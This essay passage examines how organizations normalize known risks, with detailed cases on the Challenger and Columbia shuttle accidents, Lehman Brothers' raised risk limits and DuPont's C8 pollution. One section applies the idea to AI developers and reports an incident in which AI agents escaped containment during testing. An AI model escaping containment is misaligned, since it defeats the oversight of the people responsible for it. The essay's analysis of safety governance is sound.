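Larger studies can partly make up for the weakness of a single case. Psychological safety is the belief that one can take personal risks at work, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with a superior, without suffering for it. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The research it reviewed links psychological safety to information sharing among individuals and groups.

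Such links are easy to overstate. If the same employee rates both how safe the team feels and how openly people talk, a good week at work may raise both scores. Frazier and colleagues therefore compared studies that took both ratings from one person with studies that took them from different sources. Most of the research also comes from countries where people tolerate uncertainty relatively well. And employees who say in a survey that they generally speak up may still not tell an executive that a launch date is impossible.

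*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) is closer to the problem at Nokia. It separates "voice", speaking up with ideas and concerns, from "silence", holding them back. In its meta-analysis, the correlation between the two was only -0.15, so how much people speak up accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how much they withhold. Someone can offer suggestions every week and still hide a serious delay.

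A meta-analysis found that psychological safety was more strongly related to silence than to voice. Voice was more strongly related to perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of the research, reports that the meta-analysis covered 162 papers and that a six-month study of employees reproduced the results and tested whether the influence also ran in the opposite direction.

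The distinction fits Nokia well. Its middle managers talked a lot in meetings, pitching products and promising dates, but kept the delays to themselves. A company that measures openness by counting suggestions could miss this. Making people feel safe also won't help much if they expect nobody to listen. Even those who do speak up may change nothing. In 1986, for example, managers overruled the engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger.

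## NASA: known faults accepted after each safe flight

The engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 were worried about a fault that NASA, the US space agency, had known about since 1977. Unlike Nokia's managers, who hid their delays, shuttle engineers measured the damage after flights, worked out how much the shuttle could stand, and presented their figures at formal reviews, after which the shuttle flew again.

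The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People come to accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Suppose the brake warning light comes on in a driver's car. On the first day she drives slowly and plans to visit a garage. After a month of uneventful trips, she no longer treats the light as a warning and sincerely tells a passenger that the car is fine.

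### A seal that should never have burned

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". The following January he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure", to which investigators found no reply.

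On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody raised this at the review before the next flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the program needed a waiver. An official in Washington signed it in March 1983, a week before a launch. For years afterward, managers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the backup ring as a working safeguard.

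After two rings burned on one flight in February 1984, Thiokol set a limit on acceptable damage. It calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5 percent on a part that should have suffered no damage. Once the limit existed, a burned ring counted as a result within the expected range instead of evidence that the design didn't work.

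Meanwhile, one of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to test for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the flame. When NASA raised the pressure to make the test more reliable, the share of flights with trouble at the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent after a second increase. Both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

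After a flight in April 1985, Thiokol found that one primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a stronger leak test would catch any that hadn't. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told investigators he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking staff then recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and the reason nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

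### The conference call

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for the next morning's launch. The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past primary rings and left soot that one engineer described as black as coal. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back. In a Thiokol bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers held a call with managers at Marshall and the launch site and recommended against launching below 53°F.

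Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes what happened next. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, had flown 24 times without one, and might now have to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, could not quantify his concern. Thiokol's people asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson. Challenger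 broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night it was trying to show that the booster would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." When evidence is thin, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Even if everyone on the call had agreed that the data were inconclusive, reversing that burden would have turned a reason to delay the launch into a reason to go ahead.

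The managers missed stronger evidence linking ring damage to cold because they compared only flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred across the whole range of temperatures. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Researchers make the same mistake when they study only companies that failed.

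### Did the managers know what they were risking?

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, gives several reasons to doubt that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. Scholars of regulation call such a decision-maker an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a safety rule when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But NASA did stop flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. The shuttle came back from every mission with something out of order, so one more anomaly didn't stand out. After a flight with a burned ring, the next often had little or no damage, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal. People who had followed every procedure also believed they had done everything possible for safety.

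Boisjoly, the seal's strongest critic, told investigators that test data on the first fraction of a second after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. If even he had been comfortable with the seal in warm weather, his managers probably weren't lying about their confidence.

The Presidential Commission put more weight on the commercial relationship. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him. The contract also gave Thiokol a reason to repair the seal, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might otherwise turn to a competitor. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow made a related criticism of Vaughan, arguing that an emphasis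 on culture obscures power. His criticism fits the night before the launch, when people with authority over the engineers overruled their objections.

Accounts also differ on who knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the seal problem and its history, so individual secrecy cannot explain the accident. Yet the chief of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal", and the officials at the top of the launch chain told investigators that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains part of this. It means that the division of work and the layers of reporting can hide how serious a problem is without anyone intending to. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Thiokol's engineers prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached NASA headquarters, it was a one-page chart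 that did not mention temperature. But individual choice also played a part, because Mulloy's superior on the call decided, as he admitted, not to pass the dispute upward.

Normalization explains the years before the accident well, but it explains the final night less well, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold and NASA could not have grown used to it. Still, when Mulloy argued with Thiokol that evening, he restated the justification that had accompanied the 1982 reclassification. Because NASA had accepted the seal for years, anyone who objected had to disprove that old reasoning.

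### Columbia and the foam

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and broken open the edge of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. But the tank shed debris from the first flight, after which technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Over the life of the program, shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles per flight.

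Foam from the left bipod ramp, near one of the struts joining the tank to the shuttle, was especially dangerous because it came off in large pieces. The board found seven cases among the 72 flights with good enough photographs. After the first, in 1983, NASA closed the problem by repairing the tiles, and its paperwork for the next flight did not mention why the foam had come off. After another in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another decided it was not a safety issue. Nobody noticed two of the seven cases until investigators reviewed old photographs in 2003.

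In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam of about 240 cubic inches broke off the tank's bipod area and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required the program to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before flying again. Managers had used that label for every earlier bipod loss they knew of. This time they declined and asked the tank's engineers to report on the cause by December 5, after the next launch. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight. Managers kept the rule but reinterpreted it as not covering this case.

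The burden of proof shifted again while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers who had seen the foam strike on film made three requests for satellite or ground-based pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain any. The managers wanted a formal requirement first, which was hard to justify without knowing how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers' concerns were outweighed by a belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and by the need to keep on schedule. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, but the board later worked out a repair and a rescue that might have saved the crew.

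NASA only partly reorganized its safety staff after Challenger. The 1986 commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA created the office without that authority, and that each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. Vaughan adds that the centers' safety offices got their funding from the activities they checked, and that NASA's safety organization could not run its own tests to challenge an engineering judgment. When budgets fell in the 1990s, NASA cut safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors. In 2003 the board again recommended an independent safety authority, this time with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It cited the US Navy's submarine program as one that did this better.

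Columbia is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she worked on the investigation board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the accident with Challenger. The foam losses, the moved deadline and the funding of the safety offices are facts regardless of who reported them, but the claim that the two accidents had the same cause is less independent of her theory.

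### Judging a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether a narrow escape makes managers more or less worried. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager running an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third ran into a problem and was saved by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

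In further experiments, people who had heard about near misses were more willing to choose a risky option than people who had not, and they felt the risk was lower. Rating a fictional manager is very different from approving a launch, and it is sometimes sensible to relax after a run of good results, a possibility Dillon and Tinsley consider. But a short run is poor evidence about rare disasters. If a booster seal fails on one flight in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 79 percent, and if it fails on one in 25, the chance is still about 38 percent. The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident were therefore weak evidence of whether the seal was fairly safe or terrible. The burned rings were better evidence than the safe landings because they showed that the joint did not work as its designers had believed.

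### Applying the idea to AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most capable AI systems face the conditions that preceded such disasters. It identifies four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. Prior success gives false assurance when people take a run without accidents as proof that a system is safe. Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who could act on it. Independent oversight erodes when a regulator and an industry grow so cooperative that the regulator stops checking.

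Their example of lost oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds a case of false assurance, in which Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence, though the airliner's version differed in important ways.

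On this account, the AI equivalent of a safe flight is a model that passes its tests and causes no visible disaster after release. Each such model makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable one. AI companies also write, run and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents escaped containment during testing, as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

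Challenger alone involved schedule pressure, confidence from past flights, information lost as it passed up the hierarchy, and safety staff who lacked independence. This doesn't fit well with the claim that such mechanisms appeared singly in the older cases but appear together at AI companies. A review of 33 studies found these dynamics in every industry it examined. But researchers who set out to apply the concept of normalization are likely to find it, so the review is weak evidence of how common it is.

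Most of the recommendations follow from the cases. Safety staff should report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release, and that chain should not be able to overrule them when they stop a release. Managers should answer safety objections in writing. Outside evaluators should be free to publish and should not be funded by the company they evaluate. Staff should be able to report incidents anonymously and without blame. Before a release, a company should write out the sequence of decisions that could plausibly lead to a failure. Each new generation of models should need its own evidence of safety, and a staged release should advance only when there is positive evidence that the next stage is safe. The company would then have to show that a release is safe, as NASA required for launches before the Challenger call.

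NASA's history most strongly supports making safety staff independent of the organization they check, because two inquiries 17 years apart found that they depended on it. It also suggests how this reform can fail, since NASA set up a safety office but withheld the authority it was meant to have. Written objections may help less. Ray objected in writing three times between 1977 and 1979, and NASA still accepted the fault.

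Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases (the third is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant) illustrate how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and such documentation generally exists only after a disaster. Engineers could also measure an eroded O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behavior in an AI model is a warning at all. And AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though awareness may not be enough if the pressures remain.

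They write that the conditions they describe are consistent with normalization, but that "consistency is not proof". Researchers leaving AI companies in protest, and companies rewriting their safety policies, could equally be signs that organizations are learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test using the published policy revisions. The revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, whereas if it is normalizing, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and their wording should become more permissive over time.

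## Lehman Brothers: risk limits raised when they were exceeded

Unlike NASA, which never had a single figure for how dangerous the shuttle was, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers had one for the risk of its whole business. It recalculated the figure every day and compared it with a limit its managers had set. Between the end of 2006 and January 2008, the managers raised the limit three times as the figure kept rising. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the largest such filing up to then.

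The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out what had happened. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) relies partly on interviews with executives who had reason to defend themselves, but also on their emails, the board's minutes and the daily risk reports.

### What the limit measured

Until 2006 Lehman mostly acquired mortgages and loans to sell them on, which its staff called the "moving" business. That year its leaders decided to go into the "storage" business as well, and keep more assets for the bank itself. They chose commercial property, private equity and leveraged loans (loans to companies already heavily in debt). These could be very profitable, but they were hard to sell in a bad market. Lehman's net assets grew from $269 billion at the end of 2006 to $397 billion in early 2008.

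A firm-wide risk limit caps how much a company could lose on everything it holds. Lehman called its measure "risk appetite" and defined it as the revenue it was "prepared to lose" in a year, according to Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a set of slides for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The measure covered losses from market movements, sudden events and defaults at 95 percent confidence, which means roughly that Lehman expected to lose more than this in only one year out of twenty.

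Suppose a bank expects $10 billion in revenue next year and needs $7 billion to cover its costs and leave an acceptable profit. It can afford to lose the other $3 billion, so it sets its risk limit at that amount. Each day the risk staff estimate what the bank could lose in a bad year. If they get $3.2 billion, the bank is $200 million over its limit and should sell some assets. But because the limit depends on a revenue forecast, managers can raise it by making the forecast more optimistic.

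Lehman's limits for single business lines were fairly soft, and its firm-wide limit was the strictest. If Lehman exceeded the firm-wide limit, a committee of top executives had to decide what to do. One witness told Valukas that the only permissible response was to cut risk at once, but most said that senior managers could also grant a temporary exception or raise the limit. Lehman, however, had told the SEC that the limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances.

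The table gives the main dates from Valukas's report.

| Date | Firm-wide limit | Measured risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | From $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion | Below the limit | Managers changed the formula as well as the limit |
| May 29, 2007 | $3.3 billion | Near the limit | Lehman announced the Archstone property deal but left it out of the measure |
| August 13, 2007 | $3.3 billion | Over the limit since about June 1, once recalculated | Risk staff added Archstone |
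| September 7, 2007 | From $3.3 billion to $3.5 billion | Over the limit on most days that month | Managers raised the limit |
| September 11, 2007 | $3.5 billion | About $3.6 billion | Managers told a board committee that Lehman was within its limit |
| October 15, 2007 | $3.5 billion | $4.27 billion | The board first heard of a breach |
| January 14, 2008 | From $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion | Within the new limit | Managers backdated the increase to December 3 |

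In the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*, a critic compared this to buying bigger clothes when the old ones get tight. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a limit based on revenue is supposed to rise when a bank earns more. But Lehman also changed the assumptions behind the calculation. Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the 2008 limit would have been about $2.5 billion under the 2007 assumptions, instead of $4.0 billion. Lehman had also assumed $21 billion in revenue, 9 percent more than in 2007, while outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion.

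### One breach, from measurement to decision

In May 2007 Lehman and the property company Tishman Speyer agreed to buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 American apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman promised up to $8.5 billion in loans, $250 million for a permanent stake, and about $2.3 billion in "bridge equity", a temporary stake that it planned to resell within months. If it found no buyers, Lehman would keep the stake and be among the first to lose money if apartment prices fell.

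Lehman's top executives discussed the Archstone deal several times and made the head of the property group find a partner to share the risk. But the risk managers said they had little influence. Nobody appears to have calculated beforehand how much the deal would add to the firm-wide risk figure, though it was clear from the start that it would push Lehman over its limit.

Lehman normally counted a deal's risk as soon as it committed to the deal. But its daily reports left out Archstone's bridge equity, one of the bank's largest risks, for almost three months, because the risk staff's first estimates varied so much that the staff considered them unreasonable and looked for a stable one. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, said she "hit the roof" when she found out. Once the staff included Archstone, the property group's measured risk rose from $689 million, below its $720 million limit,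 to $1.23 billion.

By then Lehman could not easily undo the deal. Investors had lost interest in commercial property over the summer, and Lehman and its partners sold only $71 million of the $4.6 billion in bridge equity. An analyst at Citigroup suggested that they might do better to pay a $1.5 billion fee and abandon the deal. Lehman's executives never seriously considered doing so, partly because they had found buyers for much of the debt, and they closed it on October 5.

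On October 2 the executives responsible for the limit temporarily approved the excess, citing unusual market conditions. Two weeks later Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, reported it to the board. Directors usually received a chart showing the bank's risk next to its limit. O'Meara had the limit taken off the chart because he did not want them to conclude that Lehman was "out of bounds", and he explained the excess aloud instead. He told them that risk had averaged $200 million over the limit the month before, but not that it was $769 million over that day or that the breaches went back to the Archstone commitment. In January the managers raised the limit again, which removed the remaining breaches from December 3 onward.

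In eight months, Lehman had failed to keep its commitment in nearly every possible way. Leaving out Archstone was close to a lapse, at least for Antoncic, who did not know about it. Lehman reinterpreted the commitment when it treated a limit it had called binding as a guideline, and revised it when it raised the limits. None of the increases was based on evidence that the assets had become safer.

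Lehman also relaxed its other limits. In late 2006 its executives stopped enforcing a cap on the size of single deals because Lehman had lost business over it, and by July 2007 they had approved about 30 leveraged loans that exceeded it. That month, as markets froze, some executives worried that Lehman could not fund all its commitments. Ian Lowitt, a senior executive, wrote to O'Meara that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

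### What the stress tests left out

Lehman also ran monthly stress tests, which estimate what a firm would lose in a particular disaster. It used 13 or 14 scenarios, including the 1987 stock market crash and the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The tests covered freely traded assets, such as stocks and bonds, but not commercial property or private equity. Until late 2007 they also left out leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made.

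Lehman at first had a reasonable explanation for leaving untraded assets out of the tests. When it designed them in about 2005, it held few such assets, and its staff thought that a short-term market shock was the wrong way to test them. The omission of the promised loans seems to have been an accident. Lehman then built its new strategy on the assets it was not testing. Its internal auditors advised in early 2007 that the tests should address assets that were hard to sell, but Lehman took no significant steps until 2008.

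That year, risk staff tried including all of Lehman's assets in its stress tests. One test produced a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the property and private equity that the regular tests left out. Another produced a loss of $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those assets. The worst case that managers showed a board committee in January 2008 was $3.2 billion. Nobody showed the larger figures to Lehman's senior management, and Lehman had bought the assets long before staff ran these tests.

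They might have acted differently if they had seen such figures earlier. In May 2007 Roger Nagioff, the new head of the bond and lending division, ordered a special stress test of the leveraged loans and took the result, a possible loss of $3.2 billion, to Richard Fuld, the chief executive. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and agreed to a plan to cut the business. Even so, Lehman promised another $25.4 billion in such loans before the cuts took effect in August, because many deals were already under negotiation.

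### What happened to the people who objected

In late 2006 Antoncic had argued unsuccessfully for a limit of $2.6 or $2.7 billion instead of $3.3 billion. In September 2007 Lehman announced that O'Meara would replace her as chief risk officer from December. He already knew he was getting the job when he edited the board's chart.

Newspapers reported that Lehman had removed Antoncic for opposing its growing holdings of risky assets. Valukas found no evidence connecting the decision to replace her to the limit breaches in the preceding months or to how managers reported them. That finding leaves open whether her earlier resistance had hurt her standing.

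The case of Michael Gelband, Nagioff's predecessor, is clearer. Gelband had resisted expanding the leveraged loans, and lost his post in May 2007 partly because he was not pursuing growth aggressively enough, although Fuld disputed this. What his colleagues believed about his removal may have mattered as much as the real reason. Nagioff thought the loan business was far too big as soon as he saw the numbers. But he and his deputy took Gelband's removal as a warning, and Nagioff believed he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld, so he waited about a month to make his case properly. Unlike Nokia's middle managers, he did deliver the bad news, but the risk to his career delayed him.

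Pay also encouraged people to take risks. Lehman had formulas that were supposed to reduce bonuses for excessive risk, but it applied them inconsistently and mostly rewarded revenue. This explains the traders' behavior better than the executives'. According to Valukas, the push for more risk came from the top, and Fuld and Joseph Gregory, the president, owned so much Lehman stock that they stood to lose heavily if the bank failed. They seem to have believed in their strategy. Lehman had expanded successfully while its rivals retreated in the downturn of 2001 and 2002, and they expected the same approach to work again.

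### Poor judgment, but within the law

Valukas looked for "colorable" claims, meaning ones with enough credible evidence for a court to find in the plaintiff's favor. He found none against Lehman's executives or directors over the firm's risk-taking. (He did find some over an accounting device that temporarily moved about $50 billion off the balance sheet.) Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, do not second-guess a decision that managers made in good faith and on an informed basis. To win, a plaintiff would have had to show that the executives were reckless or irrational. Lehman's risk limits were voluntary and meant to help executives make decisions, so exceeding the limits broke no law.

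He also gave the executives' side. Risk managers are more cautious than dealmakers, so their objections alone do not prove that a deal was foolish. Lehman had largely avoided some of the investments that ruined other banks, and its leaders had considered Archstone's risks for weeks before accepting them.

Valukas's testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), was harsher. He said Lehman's models had correctly shown that it was taking too much risk, but managers had adjusted the limits to suit their business goals instead of adjusting the goals to fit the limits. In 2006 and 2007 the risk staff also reported to the head of a business line, although SEC rules required them to be independent. Valukas believed that Lehman would never have bought Archstone if it had kept to its limits, but he stressed that its failure had many causes.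 Lehman ultimately ran out of cash. Smaller property holdings would have made lenders less nervous, but nobody can say whether that would have been enough to save the firm in September 2008.

The two documents are consistent. A company that sets its own limit can generally change it, whether the limit is a bank's risk appetite or a capability threshold like those Anthropic rewrote between 2023 and 2026. Only an outsider could have made Lehman keep to its limit, and the SEC did not try. It received monthly figures and learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20 percent over its limit, but it only asked whether the right executives knew.

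Other officials had better tests but were no more willing to act on the results. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York designed two test scenarios for Lehman, called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes Valukas's finding that Lehman failed both. Lehman failed three such tests in all, according to Courthouse News. The Federal Reserve regarded the SEC as Lehman's supervisor, while the SEC's chairman at the time maintained that his agency had legal authority only over Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. His successor, Mary Schapiro, later conceded that the SEC could have pushed its authority further.

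### Did banks with stronger risk managers do better?

Lehman's case alone cannot show whether a more powerful risk officer would have made a difference. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared just over 70 of the largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, using their public filings from the mid-1990s to 2010. They used six features to build an index of how strong each bank's risk controls were. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with finance experience and whether it met more often than was usual.

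The pay comparison is a clever way to measure a chief risk officer's status. If one bank pays its risk officer 60 percent of what its chief executive earns and another pays 10 percent, the first bank probably listens to its risk officer more.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Over the longer period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

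This doesn't prove that strong risk managers made the banks safer. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer gets credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, such as a long tradition of prudence. It doesn't remove the effect of a board that becomes more cautious and then does both. The bias could also run in the other direction, because a bank planning to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer first, which would hide some of the benefit.

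The index also measures what banks disclosed about their organization, which can differ from how they made decisions. Lehman was not in the sample because it was an investment bank. It would have earned some credit for having a chief risk officer who sat on the committee responsible for the firm-wide limit, but its executives overruled her.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The reporting line may not be the cause here either,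 because boards that want to hear from a risk officer are probably unusual in other ways.

A direct line to the board would have made it harder to keep the size of Lehman's breaches from the directors, but it is less clear whether they would have acted. Several told Valukas they would have liked to know more and would have asked managers about it, but none said the information would have changed their views.

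### Rules from outside

After the crisis, the United States stopped relying as much on banks to restrain themselves. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to run annual stress tests of large banks. The Federal Reserve chooses the scenarios, includes the loans and property that a bank might prefer to leave out, and restricts dividends if the bank would end up with too little capital. Under a 2014 rule, large bank holding companies must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. Banks can still raise their own internal limits, but the Federal Reserve sets the minimum capital they must hold.

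Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a discouraging test of these rules. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. This lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk, much as Lehman's new formula had done. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, though the rules required one.

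The case provides less evidence about the Federal Reserve's stress tests, because Congress and regulators had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018 and 2019, and Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first such test until 2024. Its supervisors did criticize its modeling of interest-rate risk in November 2022 and were planning to downgrade its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished.

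## DuPont: a known harm that fell on other people

Lehman's leaders lost much of their own money when the bank failed. When a factory contaminates its neighbors' water, the people who run it may lose nothing for decades. Starting in 1951, the American chemical company DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon using PFOA, a compound it called C8. By 2003, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the air, land and water.

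Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against DuPont. They conclude that polluting may well have been the best choice for the company's shareholders, although the harm it caused far exceeded the cost of preventing it.

### What the company knew by 1984

DuPont's chief toxicologist found in the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of the decade DuPont knew that C8 does not break down in nature and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant employees who had worked with C8, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to prove a cause. DuPont still moved its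 female workers out of the unit, but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbors.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and other places nearby, and tests found C8 in the water supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Managers met at headquarters that May. As Shapira and Zingales describe it, they could stop using C8, keep using it and pay for equipment to cut emissions, or keep using it without that equipment. Giving up C8 would have put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. An incinerator would have cost about $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

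DuPont carried on without the incinerator. According to the campaign group EWG (2003), the plant's releases rose from an estimated 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999.

### When prevention pays

A company that cares only about profit will pay to prevent a harm if prevention costs less than the penalty it expects. In algebra, it pays when

C < p × L / (1 + r)^t

where C is the cost of prevention, p is the probability that somebody will hold the company liable, L is what it would then have to pay, r is the yearly interest rate, and t is the number of years until it pays. The division by (1 + r)^t reflects the fact that a company can invest money it does not yet owe.

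Suppose a filter costs $2 million, and a factory owner sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay $50 million for the pollution it would stop. If the owner would have to pay next year, at 8 percent interest, the expected penalty is worth about $4.6 million today, so the filter is worth buying. If the owner would have to pay in 20 years, the expected penalty is worth only about $1.1 million today, and a profit-maximizing owner doesn't buy the filter.

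To apply the rule to DuPont, Shapira and Zingales assume that managers in 1984 foresaw exactly what the company would pay if it was caught. They discount each payment at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | Less than $0.1 million |
| Settlement with residents over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
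| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | About $350 million | $49 million |
| Federal settlement for not reporting risks | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
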